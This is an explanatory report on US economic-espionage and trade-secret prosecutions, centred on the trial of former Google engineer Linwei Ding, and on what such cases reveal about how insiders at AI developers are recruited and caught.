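# What prosecutions for stealing technology secrets show about recruiting insiders at AI developers

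## What the law punishes and what a case can establish

Under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, taking an employer's technical secrets to another firm is a federal crime in the United States. Prosecutors have used the act against engineers and scientists in fields from drugs to turbines, often alleging that the customer was a foreign firm or government. Taiwan and South Korea prosecute similar conduct under their own laws. In recent years, prosecutors have also charged people from AI developers, the companies that train large AI models.

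These cases provide evidence about how hard it would be for a state to get an insider at an AI developer, meaning a person whose job gives authorised access to the company's systems, premises or information. Court files are the main public source because intelligence services do not publish their successes and companies have little reason to describe thefts they can keep quiet. In court, witnesses testify under oath, the defence can challenge the prosecution's account, and a judge or jury decides what the evidence proves. But courts see only people who were caught, and they decide only the questions the law requires them to, which often do not include who recruited whom.

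### What there is to steal

The two kinds of secret that matter most at an AI developer are model weights and algorithmic secrets. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has them, along with suitable software and hardware, can run the model without paying to train it. Algorithmic secrets are know-how about designing and training models, such as which methods work, which settings to use, and which expensive experiments failed. They can fit in a document or in a person's memory.

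An insider can help steal model weights and algorithmic secrets in different ways. Weights are stored in files on guarded servers, so a useful insider is one who can access those files or let somebody else in. The files are also large enough to be hard to move. A researcher learns algorithmic secrets by doing the job and can leave with some of them without transferring a file.

Under the U.S. Code's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure* title, any form of technical, scientific or business information, including programs and code, can be a trade secret if it meets two conditions. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep it secret, and it must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Unreleased model weights easily fit this definition, but weights that a company has published for anyone to download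 do not.

"Reasonable measures" is a modest standard. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* (2024) gives the example of the tyre maker Goodyear, which had a fence, a security checkpoint, confidentiality agreements and a ban on visitors' photographs. An appeals court thought that a jury could find these measures reasonable, and added that a company need not hide its machines from the employees who work with them. So a file may still be a trade secret in law even if hundreds of staff can open it.

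According to the Congressional Research Service, the Justice Department holds that a person who memorises a trade secret and passes it on can be guilty of theft. The department also accepts that the Act does not cover people who use knowledge and skill they lawfully gained at work, and it advises prosecutors to look for tangible evidence of copying. An engineer who downloads a thousand pages is therefore much easier to prosecute than a researcher who memorises the ten most important ones. So court records will probably contain many cases of downloading and very few of memorisation, however common each actually is.

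### The two offences

The Act creates two crimes in the U.S. Code. *Economic espionage* (§ 1831) covers theft for the benefit of a foreign state, and *Theft of trade secrets* (§ 1832) covers theft for anyone's economic benefit. Both forbid taking, copying, downloading or sending a trade secret without authorisation, or receiving one knowing it was stolen.

| | Theft of trade secrets (§ 1832) | Economic espionage (§ 1831) |
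|---|---|---|
| Intended beneficiary | Anyone other than the owner, including the thief | A foreign government, foreign instrumentality or foreign agent |
| Kind of benefit | Economic | Any kind, including strategic or reputational |
| State of mind about the benefit | Intent | Intent, or knowledge that it will follow |
| Harm to the owner | Defendant must intend it or know it will follow | Not an element |
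| Link to commerce | Secret must relate to a product or service in, or intended for, interstate or foreign commerce | Not an element |
| Maximum prison term | 10 years | 15 years |
| Maximum fine, individual | $250,000 | $5 million |
| Maximum fine, organisation | $5 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater | $10 million or three times the secret's value, whichever is greater |

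These maximums apply to each count, and a court can exceed the maximum fine, up to twice the gain or loss from the crime. Neither offence requires that anyone actually profited, because intent is enough. Courts have disagreed about how much the defendant must know. Some require only knowledge that the information was proprietary, while others require proof that the defendant knew it had the general character of a trade secret.

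To convict under § 1831, prosecutors have to prove that the defendant intended or knew that the offense would benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent. A foreign instrumentality is any body that a foreign government substantially owns, controls, sponsors, commands, manages or dominates. A foreign agent is an officer, employee or other representative of a foreign government. A private company is neither just because it is based in Beijing.

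### Attempts and conspiracies that delivered nothing

Both sections also punish attempts and conspiracies, with the same maximum penalties. An attempt requires intent to commit the crime and a substantial step towards it. A conspiracy requires an agreement and at least one act by a member to further it. Judge Rendell (1998) explained in *United States of America v. Kai-lo Hsu*, an early appeal under the Act, that neither offence requires the information involved to be a real trade secret.

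According to the indictment in that case, a manager at Yuen Foong Paper, a Taiwanese company that hoped to move into biotechnology, went looking in 1995 for Bristol-Myers Squibb's methods of making the cancer drug Taxol. The broker she found was an undercover FBI agent. A colleague of hers told the agent to try paying Bristol-Myers employees for the formulas, and she later named a price of $400,000 in cash, stock and royalties for one corrupt scientist. The scientist the agent produced worked for Bristol-Myers but was cooperating with the FBI. In June 1997 the buyers reviewed documents stamped "confidential" at a meeting in a Philadelphia hotel, and agents then came in and arrested two of them.

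The defendants asked to see those documents without redactions. They argued that if the papers held no trade secrets, there had been nothing to steal. Rendell held that this would be no defence, because guilt for an attempt depends on the circumstances as the defendant believes them to be. The opposite rule would have forced the FBI to give suspected thieves real secrets in every sting. However, another appeals court has questioned whether a person who sells information that is already public has taken a substantial step towards committing a crime.

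A sting like this one is evidence about the buyer. If the allegations are right, a company was ready to bribe an insider and had a price in mind. The sting did not show whether a real Bristol-Myers scientist would have taken the money, because the only one offered to the company was playing a part. The same caution applies to cases involving foreign governments. The Justice Department's *Jury Convicts Chinese Intelligence Officer of Espionage Crimes* reports that Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, was convicted of conspiracy and attempt.

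### Who starts it

An insider can come to pass secrets out by four routes. The examples here are invented.

- Recruitment by a state service: an intelligence officer posing as a conference organiser pays an engineer at an AI developer to lecture abroad, and on the second visit asks for internal design files.
- Recruitment by a company: a start-up offers a chip designer a large block of shares on the understanding that the designer will bring the current employer's drawings.
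- Self-started theft: an engineer whom nobody has approached copies training code in the last month at work, hoping to raise money for a new firm with it.
- Placement: a security service tells a graduate already in its pay to apply for a job at an AI developer, and the developer hires her.

When a company recruits an insider, a state is behind the recruitment only if the company is state-owned or the evidence shows that it was acting for a government.

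These routes differ in who initiated the theft, but they do not match the two offences, because § 1831 depends on who was to benefit. That makes the cases easy to misread. The issue arose directly in the appeal of Xiaoqing Zheng, an engineer at General Electric (GE) who set up turbine-parts companies in China, sought money for them from local governments there, and sent GE files to himself and to his nephew in China. Zheng argued that economic espionage requires proof of intelligence activity that a foreign government sponsored or coordinated. His argument had some support. The senators managing the bill in 1996 had urged that limit in cases about foreign corporations, and Rendell's opinion had described § 1831 as designed only for such activity.

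In *United States v. Zheng*, Judge Nardini (2024) rejected the argument. In his reading, the senators were advising prosecutors about priorities, and the section's text concerns only the defendant's own intent or knowledge, not what a government does. He wrote that a "volunteer spy" is as guilty under § 1831 as one whom a foreign government recruits and directs.

So a conviction for either economic espionage or plain theft does not establish whether a state recruited anybody. The choice of charge depends on more than the facts of the case. Under the Justice Department's *Economic Espionage* policy, prosecutors need approval from the head of the department's National Security Division to charge § 1831. In deciding whether to bring either charge, they weigh any evidence of a foreign government's involvement, the harm to the owner, the type of secret, the civil remedies available and the deterrent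 value of a prosecution.

### What each stage of a case proves

A federal case often begins with a complaint, in which an investigator swears to enough facts to persuade a judge that there is probable cause to believe the suspect committed a crime. Journalists rely heavily on complaints, which tend to be vivid and detailed, although the defence has had no chance to answer them. An indictment is more formal because a grand jury of citizens approves it, but the grand jury hears only the prosecution and the standard is still probable cause.

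An indictment alone establishes little, as a case that ended in July 2026 shows. In 2012, prosecutors charged Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company, and three subsidiaries with a scheme to obtain DuPont's process for making a white pigment. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case*, a law firm's note on the prosecution, recounts more than a decade of argument over how to serve papers on the companies and whether they had immunity, a trial that began on 7 July, and a dismissal on 13 July at the government's request. Prosecutors gave no reason for the dismissal, which was with prejudice, so they cannot bring the charges again. A jury convicted the engineer at the centre of the alleged scheme in 2014, but the allegations against the companies remain unproven.

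Most federal defendants plead guilty rather than go to trial. A plea establishes the facts that the defendant admits, usually in a statement negotiated by the two sides, and prosecutors commonly drop other charges in return. The plea is good evidence for those facts but poor evidence about anything the lawyers left out. Either side might prefer to leave out an approach by a foreign official, for example.

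The District of Massachusetts' *Theft of Trade Secrets (Economic Espionage Act)* jury instruction sets a higher standard at trial, requiring jurors to be convinced of each element beyond a reasonable doubt. A guilty verdict therefore establishes the elements of that count, but not every part of the prosecutor's story. An acquittal means the jury had a reasonable doubt about at least one element. If the jurors cannot agree, there is no finding either way.

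Zheng faced twelve counts at trial. In March 2022 the jury convicted him of conspiracy to commit economic espionage, acquitted him on four counts and could not agree on the other seven, including conspiracy to steal trade secrets. The conviction did not require the GE files to be trade secrets, because the judge had told the jury that a reasonable belief that they were trade secrets was enough.

After a verdict, the defence can ask for a judgment of acquittal, a ruling by the judge that no reasonable jury could have convicted on the evidence. Zheng asked for one, arguing that he had meant at most to benefit himself, through a business that happened to suit Chinese policy. The trial judge let the conviction stand, reasoning that a person can intend to benefit both himself and a government. Such motions do sometimes succeed. In August 2026 a judge threw out the seven economic espionage convictions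 of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, but kept the theft convictions, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). Such a ruling is a finding about the strength of the proof, and prosecutors can appeal it, as The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* points out.

An appeal adds limited certainty about the facts because the appeals court does not hear the witnesses again. It reads the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and asks whether any rational jury could have convicted. When the court upheld Zheng's conviction in August 2024, it settled what § 1831 means in New York and the neighbouring states in its jurisdiction, but it made no finding of its own about what Zheng had intended.

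### Civil suits

The owner of a secret can also sue. A civil claim needs no prosecutor or grand jury and cannot send anyone to prison, and the owner has to show only that its version is more likely true than not. The threshold for knowledge is also lower. Under the U.S. Code, it is enough that the person who acquired the secret had reason to know that someone had obtained it by improper means, which include bribery and inducing an employee to break a duty of secrecy. Reverse engineering and independent discovery are lawful. The owner has three years to sue from when it discovered the taking, or should have. It can win an injunction and damages, plus up to twice the amount of those damages if the taking was wilful and malicious.

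Two features limit what a civil case can reveal about recruitment. The plaintiff does not have to prove that a foreign government was involved, so the court need not decide whether one was. Many suits also settle, leaving a complaint but no findings. The statute also protects people who change jobs. A judge may not bar someone from a new job, or attach conditions to it, merely because of what that person knows. If a researcher who knows a developer's algorithmic secrets leaves, the developer may have no remedy until there is evidence of threatened misuse.

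### Five questions for every case

Cases this different are hard to compare by their charges alone. Five questions bear more directly on recruitment, and the Zheng opinion is a fair test of how well they can be answered from a good record.

1. Who made the first approach? Neither offence has this as an element, so the answer depends on what happened to come out. The opinion describes no approach by an intelligence officer. It does record that in 2012 China's Thousand Talents Program selected Zheng. This was a talent programme, a government scheme that offers money or posts to experts who bring their knowledge to the country. His companies then went to local officials for funds, and the officials did not have to come to him.
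2. Who was to benefit? Zheng and his companies, plainly, and on the one count where the jury convicted, the Chinese state or bodies under it as well.
3. What access did the person have? Zheng was a principal engineer who developed turbine seals, and much of what he took concerned his own field. An equivalent employee at an AI developer might have design documents to hand and no route to the weights.
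4. How did someone find the theft? By luck, at first. FBI agents in Cincinnati, working on an unrelated investigation, came across a talk that Zheng had given at a university in Nanjing, and word reached GE. He had told GE about one of his companies nearly two years earlier, and GE had seen no immediate conflict of interest.
5. How did the case end? For Zheng, with a sentence of 24 months, against an advisory range of 63 to 78. His nephew, whom prosecutors charged as his partner in China, was still a fugitive when the appeals court ruled.

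## The trial of Google engineer Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding wrote software for Google's AI data centres in California while he looked first for a job in China and later for investors there. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him on seven counts of theft of trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. An FBI official quoted in the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* called it the first conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges. In August the judge acquitted him of the espionage counts and let the theft convictions stand.

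The case is unusually informative about recruitment because prosecutors showed the jury Ding's private messages on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. The messages run from 2020 to late 2023, so they help show who was courting him, what they wanted and how much he had already copied by then. The Wire China, a magazine about Chinese business, published a long account of those exhibits and the testimony. Most of the other dates here come from the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), which expanded the charges a year after Ding's arrest.

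### A headhunter and six companies

Ding earned his first degree in Dalian, moved to California at 23 and worked for the chip-design firms Marvell Semiconductor and Cadence Design Systems. He joined Google in May 2019, where he worked on the software that runs graphics processing units (GPUs), one of the two kinds of chip that Google uses to train AI models. The other is the tensor processing unit (TPU), which Google designs itself. The job gave him authorised access to confidential documents about the chips, the machines that house them and the software that joins thousands of them into one supercomputer.

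Ding took notes constantly. He summarised a self-help book in the Notes app on his work laptop, and he pasted in text and screenshots from Moma, Google's internal website.

In August 2020 Ding began exchanging messages with Julian Li, a recruiter in China. It is unclear which of them wrote first. The conversation lapsed until May 2021, when Ding sent Li a CV. Over the next year Li put him in touch with six companies, with little success. Meituan, a delivery company, thought he had too little experience in developing GPUs. Another firm worried that Google's engineers adapt badly elsewhere because Google builds so much of its own infrastructure. The companies were filling vacancies and were selective about candidates; they would hardly have turned Ding away if somebody in China had been determined to recruit an insider at Google.

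In April 2022 Li introduced Ding to Yuan Ye, the chairman of Beijing Rongshu Lianzhi Technology. The payments company Ant Group had recently invested in Rongshu, a start-up that worked on secure data processing. Yuan needed a chief technology officer, and the two men spoke by video in May. On 21 May Ding converted 129 of his notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal Google account. By the end of July he had uploaded nearly 600 documents, 55 of which prosecutors later charged as trade secrets.

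Rongshu's written offer came in June: 100,000 yuan a month (about $14,800), with an annual bonus and shares. Ding accepted.

The prospect of a job may well have prompted Ding to move files out of Google's network without anybody asking him for them. The call and the first uploads fell in the same month, which would also fit a trade of files for a job, but the messages that The Wire China quotes contain no request for files before the uploads began. Ding had also been copying documents since before he knew Yuan. Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* reports that prosecutors told the jury he had copied and uploaded documents over the 18 months ending in April 2023. That would put the start in late 2021, when Li was still sending him to interviews. He seems to have begun moving the notes out of Google's network only in May 2022.

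In August, Yuan sent Ding a screenshot that mentioned Moma and asked whether he had heard of it. Ding replied that he knew it completely. Yuan suggested that Ding tell Rongshu's software group about it the following Thursday, and Ding said it would be better to wait until he was back. When Yuan asked about confidentiality, Ding answered that the documents were confidential but that knowledge was not, once a person had left the job.

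This exchange looks more like a company asking an insider for his employer's secrets than any other that has been published, but it is hard to interpret. Yuan wanted to hear about Google's internal library, but he also asked what the rules were, and he may have done so out of scruple or to gauge the risk. Ding's answer is close to the Justice Department's distinction between copied material and a worker's own skill. However, he still worked for Google when he answered, and he had already uploaded hundreds of the documents.

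### From Rongshu to a company of his own

Ding spent almost five months in China, from 29 October 2022 to 25 March 2023, while still employed by Google. OpenAI released ChatGPT during that stay, and Rongshu's plans changed. In January Yuan wrote that it was time to build a team and asked which core people Ding could bring in. By February they had a document called "Plan C", under which they would buy many Nvidia chips and build a supercomputer able to train a large language model.

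They hired a consultancy to help them raise $5 million to $8 million. Yuan named the project Zhisuan, meaning "smart computing". The pitch document credited Ding with leading the design of Google's accelerator system, though The Wire China describes him as a mid-level engineer. In April they met three well-known investment firms, IDG Capital, Sequoia's Chinese arm and Sinovation Ventures, but none invested. Sinovation's staff had found too little technical detail to judge whether the plan would work.

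Ding resigned from Rongshu in late April, and his last upload from this period was on 2 May. On 30 May he applied on his own to MiraclePlus, a Beijing start-up incubator founded by Lu Qi, who once ran Microsoft's search engine Bing. MiraclePlus invests $300,000 in each company it accepts, in return for 7 per cent of the shares.

Prosecutors said that Ding cheated to get into the incubator MiraclePlus. He submitted a demonstration video which, they alleged, showed technology that Google had built. He named as a referee Aamer Mahmood, a Google vice-president of engineering who had never met him, and gave an email address that prosecutors said Ding controlled. When a MiraclePlus intern wrote to that address to arrange a call, a reply in Mahmood's name asked for a phone call instead of video. Ding then installed a voice-changing program on his work laptop. Nobody has established whether the call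 took place, but MiraclePlus admitted him at the end of August. If the prosecutors' account is right, Ding deceived MiraclePlus, so it is unlikely to have sponsored the theft.

### Pitches to the Chinese state

State bodies first appear in the story at this point, months after the main uploads had ended. In October 2023 Ding incorporated Shanghai Zhisuan Technology and hired three people, one of them part-time. They spent the next weeks travelling around China in search of partners.

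- Lingang Group, a state-owned enterprise in Shanghai, was the most promising. Ding told Lu in early November that it would invest 10 million yuan and provide computing power if Lu also took part.
- In Chongqing he met officials of a government-sponsored technology zone that had recently made AI a priority.
- Zhisuan signed an agreement with an institute at Southwest University of Science and Technology to apply together for national and provincial research projects.
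- On 24 November Ding presented the company at MiraclePlus's Demo Day in Beijing. His slides listed prospective customers, among them the state-owned supercomputer maker Sugon and a think tank under China's industry ministry. They also offered to replicate and upgrade the platform that Google had built.

In November Ding circulated an investor presentation that cited national policies on AI, including a 2017 notice from the State Council, China's central government. In early December he applied to a talent programme run by Shanghai's Xuhui district, writing that he would help China reach an international standard of computing power. An internal memo dated 14 December set out plans to sell to government agencies and universities.

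As far as the published evidence shows, Ding was the one trying to persuade others in these dealings. He applied to the talent programme a year and a half after his first upload, so the application cannot have caused the theft, although he might have known about such programmes all along. The timing matters because the FBI warns that such programmes encourage theft, which makes an application look like a sign of recruitment.

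### What he took

Prosecutors sorted the secrets into seven categories, which covered the internal design of the TPU, the machines and software built around TPUs and GPUs, and a custom network card, called a SmartNIC, that moves data quickly between machines. The papers concerned how to build and run a supercomputer for training large models, and none of the categories covered model weights.

Reports of the case give very different figures for the quantity, mainly because they count different things.

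| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| 105 documents | The documents that prosecutors charged as trade secrets |
| 2,425 pages, or "more than two thousand" | The pages alleged to contain those secrets |
| 1,255 documents, or "more than 1,000 files" | Everything uploaded between May 2022 and spring 2023 |
| About 14,000 pages | The estimated length of those 1,255 documents, which included 4,374 screenshots |
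| "More than 500 files" | An earlier count by prosecutors, which some later reports repeat |
| 66 files | A separate upload in December 2023 |

Prosecutors charged about one in twelve of the documents Ding took, and about one in six of the pages, as trade secrets. The full totals are a fair measure of how much left Google's network unnoticed, but the charged documents are a better measure of the loss. Even that measure depends on which documents prosecutors chose. The judge had jurors mark on the verdict form which documents they believed were stolen trade secrets, and they convicted Ding in all seven categories.

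### The defence

Ding's lawyers did not deny the copying. One of them, Lora Krsulich, told the jury that he had taken notes to retain what he had learned at work, and that he was looking to start a company while still employed, as many engineers in Silicon Valley do. Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026) reports her argument that Google and the prosecutors were turning the company's staff rules into criminal law. The defence also argued that the documents did not qualify as trade secrets. Its expert, Steve Novak, had read all 105 and thought it very implausible that anyone could use them to replicate even parts of Google's system.

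The defence's best factual point was that prosecutors offered no evidence that Ding had forwarded the alleged secrets to anyone, or opened them after uploading them. Prosecutors did not need such evidence, because copying without authorisation is enough for a conviction if they prove intent. To show intent, they could cite his pitches to investors, in which he offered to rebuild Google's platform. He had also downloaded the stolen files to his own computer in December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, so he evidently remembered that he had them.

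FBI agents interviewed Ding when they searched his house in January 2024, but they did not read him his rights, and the judge excluded the interview from the trial. Ding told the agents that he had taken the confidential notes only for his career and had not tried to sell them. When an agent pointed out that this career meant starting a Chinese company that Google might regard as a competitor, Ding said he had not thought of it like that.

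The absence of any transfer is strong evidence that Ding was not stealing to order, because a customer who had commissioned the theft in May 2022 would presumably have wanted delivery within the next nineteen months. It is weaker evidence that he did not pass on what he knew in conversation. He worked with Rongshu's team for months, and a talk to its software group would have left no file transfer to find.

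### How Google missed it

The US Department of Justice listed Google's security measures at length in the indictment to show that they were reasonable. Google had guards, cameras and badge readers. Its data loss prevention software logged certain transfers out of the network. The network automatically limited the access of employees who travelled to China. If someone logged in from one place while their badge opened a door in another, the system was supposed to raise an "Impossible Location Signal" and alert the security team. Despite these measures, Google took nineteen months to catch Ding.

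Matt Linton, a member of Google's security team, explained part of the failure in court. Ding had pasted material into his notes, which stripped out the authors' names and folder details that the monitoring software used to recognise sensitive documents. Google also had a great deal to monitor, as the software that tracks uploads and downloads recorded six million events a day.

Google first became suspicious of Ding in December 2023, seven months after the main uploads had stopped. On 2 December, while in China, he uploaded 66 files to a second personal account. Some contained information about Google employees, and the security team suspected that he was about to leave and take colleagues with him. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said that he had no other job and was not looking for one, and that he wanted the files as evidence of his work.

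Fuller had Ding sign a "self-deletion affidavit" stating that he had searched his devices and accounts and had permanently deleted any non-public Google material. Google relied on Ding's word, and Fuller closed the case. Google's logs had recorded the uploads of 2022 and 2023, but the company discovered them only when it searched Ding's network history three weeks later.

On the same day, Ding's laptop was connecting from China while his badge was opening a door in California. He had left the badge with an intern and asked her to scan it from time to time, which she did on 4, 6 and 8 December. The Impossible Location Signal was meant to detect such mismatches, yet Google failed to flag this one. The intern testified that she had not known about Ding's start-up and that people often scanned badges for each other after Google told staff to return to the office.

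Ding resigned on 26 December. Two days later he tried to open a batch of internal documents but was denied access to some of them. That night someone outside Google, whose identity is not public, told the company about his presentation at Demo Day. Google suspended his access within about an hour.

The next morning Ding entered the campus on a guest badge, deleted thousands of PDF files from his laptop and removed the voice changer before Google locked the machine remotely. The company collected his devices on 4 January and went to the FBI on 5 January. Agents broke down his door on 6 January, the day before he was due to fly to Beijing on a one-way ticket.

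Some accounts give Google more credit than this sequence of events supports. Prosecutors wrote in a heading of the indictment that Google had detected the theft, but the text below it attributes only the December upload to detection. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, acknowledged that Google's security had not prevented the initial theft but said its tracking had given investigators enough evidence to bring espionage charges. That is true of the logs, which let Google and the FBI reconstruct a year of uploads once they knew where to look, but it does not explain how the theft came to light. Google's monitoring flagged 66 files, and the company ended its inquiry into them after getting a signed promise.

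Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese espionage cases, called Google's insider-threat security "horrific". He also said Ding had advertised what he took more blatantly than other defendants. Ding came to Google's attention because he used the company's name to raise money on a stage in Beijing. An insider quietly passing files to one customer would have had no reason to do that, and might not have been caught.

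### Why the espionage convictions fell

After an eleven-day trial, the jury took less than three hours to convict Ding on all fourteen counts. But District Judge Vince Chhabria had been uneasy about the espionage charges from the start. At a hearing in April 2025, he said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

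Chhabria nevertheless allowed the charges to go ahead in June 2025. Ding had argued that economic espionage requires a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft, and the thief to have disclosed the secrets. Chhabria rejected both arguments based on the text of § 1831, as the appeals court in New York had rejected the first in Zheng's case. Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets* (2025) reports that he found the memo about selling to public universities and city governments enough to support the charge, but doubted the theories that relied on Ding's knowledge of China's AI policies and his wish to further them. He thought it "dubious" that Ding meant to benefit the government, rather than take an opportunity it was offering. He also warned that a benefit to China as a country would not be enough.

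At trial, prosecutors had to prove what Ding intended or knew when he committed the theft, but they did not have to produce a Chinese official who had recruited him. Their case was weak on timing, because each espionage count in the indictment covered a period that ended on 17 April 2023, while the evidence of dealings with state bodies came from the following autumn.

Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reports that, at a hearing in June 2026, Chhabria said he found it very hard to infer what Ding had intended in April from what he did in September or October. Prosecutors gave two answers.

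Casey Boome argued that a reasonable jury could find that Ding had planned to work with Chinese state bodies as early as May 2022 and carried out the plan later. This is possible, but the jury would have to infer when he formed that intention from events more than a year afterwards. In between, Ding had joined one private company, pitched to three private investors and applied to a private incubator.

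Boome's colleague Molly Priedeman argued that the December 2023 download, made after Ding had pitched to Lingang and others, was part of the same continuing crime. Chhabria thought the theft had been complete in April. He added that the government had never told the jury that the December download was itself a theft. Ding's lawyer said prosecutors could have fixed this with a few sentences at trial.

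Chhabria had already refused a retrial over the claim that prosecutors had improperly excluded jurors of Chinese descent. He dealt with the theft counts first, upholding the seven convictions on 29 June and finding "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had intended to benefit himself and Zhisuan when he uploaded the files. MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026) quotes the judge's description of Zhisuan as a company that Ding was then forming with a business partner in China. That partner was presumably Yuan, since Zhisuan was first the name of a Rongshu project.

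On 20 August Judge Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts. Besides discussing the dates, he wrote in passages quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026) that the trial had produced no sign that the people Ding worked with in China had government ties, or that Ding planned to give trade secrets to an official. In the judge's view, Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by the last months of 2023.

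That last remark makes it uncertain whether better-drafted charges would have saved the case. If prosecutors had charged the December download as a separate theft, they would have had evidence of state contacts from the right period. They would still have had to persuade this judge that hoping to sell a service to a state-owned company amounts to intending the theft to benefit the state. His 2025 ruling suggests that such a hope could qualify, but the tone of the later order suggests that he was not much impressed by the proof.

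The best-known phrase from the order, reported in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, is that the evidence showed a theft that was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble". The words suit Ding's business much better than his copying, which followed the same procedure for about a year and got some 14,000 pages past one of the world's best-equipped security teams. Chhabria may have meant the whole venture, since he also found that Ding had never used the documents to build a product and seemed incapable of getting his start-up off the ground. *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (Adams and Brown, 2026), an analysis of the ruling by two lawyers, likewise concludes that a defendant's ineptitude can undermine proof of intent to help a foreign government.

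The Next Web put the result neatly: the government "proved a theft and did not prove a state."

### Sentence, sanctions and appeals

With the espionage counts gone, the advisory sentencing range was far below the maximum for theft. Ding's lawyers argued for a range of zero to six months, saying Google had suffered no actual loss and prosecutors could not show he had intended to cause one. They asked for three months of home confinement and no restitution, according to MLex's *Ex-Google engineer seeks home confinement in trade secrets case* (2026).

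Chhabria thought a sentence of up to six months was too short for what Ding had done, according to *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (Rosen, 2026). On 1 September he sentenced Ding to twelve months less a day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution. *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (Miller, 2026) puts the fine at $2,500, while *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (Business Today, 2026) puts it at $25,000. With either fine, the penalty is mild compared with the maximums, and the prison term is half of Zheng's.

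The executive branch then took a harder line. On 19 October the State Department announced sanctions on five Chinese entities under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, a January 2023 law targeting foreign parties that take part in or benefit from significant theft of American trade secrets. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) lists them as Zhisuan, the MiraclePlus management company, two of its venture funds and a partnership that one of the funds owns. The sanctions bar Americans from investing in the five entities or buying significant amounts of their shares or bonds. ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) reported that the Chinese government strongly objected.

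The sanctions are weak evidence about who was behind the theft. The State Department does not have to prove its case to a jury, and none of the five names on the list is a government body. Four of them belong to the incubator that prosecutors themselves say Ding tricked with a false referee. Rongshu, the company that offered him a job during the weeks when he first copied files, is not on the list.

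Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. As of August, the Justice Department had not said whether it would challenge the acquittals, and no report of a government appeal has appeared since.

### Who recruited Ding

Rongshu recruited Ding as an executive. The evidence does not show that it recruited him to steal, and nobody proved that it was acting for a state. Ding appears to have started the uploads on his own initiative, though he made them during a job search in which his knowledge of Google was his main asset. Yuan asked him about Google's internal library and wanted names of people to hire, and investors wanted more technical detail. Someone in that position could see that documents would be useful without an intelligence officer directing him.

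The lack of a known state recruiter is more significant here than in most cases, because prosecutors had Ding's devices, two of his Google accounts and years of his messages. They also had strong reason to look for an official who had prompted the theft, since finding one would have greatly helped to prove the espionage counts. Instead, they showed the jury pitch slides, a talent-programme application and a sales memo. Someone may still have approached him in person during his five months in China, where a conversation might leave no record, but nothing that came out at trial suggests this.

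The terms on which Ding agreed to leave Google are more worrying for AI developers. Rongshu offered a salary of about $178,000 a year, which is not especially high for an engineer in Silicon Valley. The attraction seems to have been the title, the shares and the chance to run something. A headhunter and a small start-up offered him these over WeChat, and he then spent five months in Beijing working for Rongshu without telling Google. An intelligence service could make the same offer through a company set up for the purpose, and an engineer in Ding's position would have had little way to tell the difference.

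## Cases in which a state service made the approach

Ding sought out Chinese officials himself, but a Chinese intelligence officer approached David Zheng, an engineer at the jet-engine maker GE Aviation, with a polite message on LinkedIn. An adviser to a Saudi prince reached two Twitter employees almost as easily, starting with a tour of the company's office. Juries convicted the Chinese officer and one of the Twitter employees, so defence lawyers had the chance to challenge much of the evidence about these approaches.

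### A lecture in China

The officer, Yanjun Xu, joined the Ministry of State Security in 2003 and rose to deputy division director in its Jiangsu province branch, in a bureau that collects scientific and technical intelligence. His job was to obtain foreign aviation technology. Judge Davis (2024), in *United States v. Yanjun Xu*, described how Xu and his colleagues invited numerous experts from foreign aviation companies to give talks in China between 2013 and 2018. Xu paid for their travel and gave them a fee after they spoke.

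Xu relied on engineers from state-owned aviation companies and the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics for the technical work. They met him before a visit to learn what technology he wanted, talked to the visitor, and afterwards assessed how valuable the information was and what to ask for next. A service that wanted an AI developer's training methods would probably need similar help, because its officers would not know on their own which answers mattered.

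Zheng specialised in the composite fan blades of GE's engines. (He is not Xiaoqing Zheng, the GE turbine engineer convicted in New York.) In March 2017 a man called Chen Feng, who claimed to head the university's international exchange office, invited him on LinkedIn to give a talk. Chen said the university would cover Zheng's costs and suggested he talk about composite materials in aircraft engines. Zheng accepted for May, when he already planned to visit family in China. He warned Chen that he had to sign an agreement barring him from sharing GE's proprietary information, but he did not tell GE about the invitation.

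Before he left, Zheng downloaded five proprietary GE training files to his personal computer without authorisation. Taking the files out of the United States required a licence. He had not yet met Xu, and Davis's account mentions the suggested subject but no request for documents at this stage.

In China, about three months after the first message, Chen introduced Zheng to Xu, who was using the name "Qu Hui" and posing as a director of the provincial science association. After the talk, Chen gave Zheng $3,500 for his travel and presentation, and Zheng understood that the money came from Xu. Xu told Zheng he was welcome to come back and speak again.

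### The trap in Belgium

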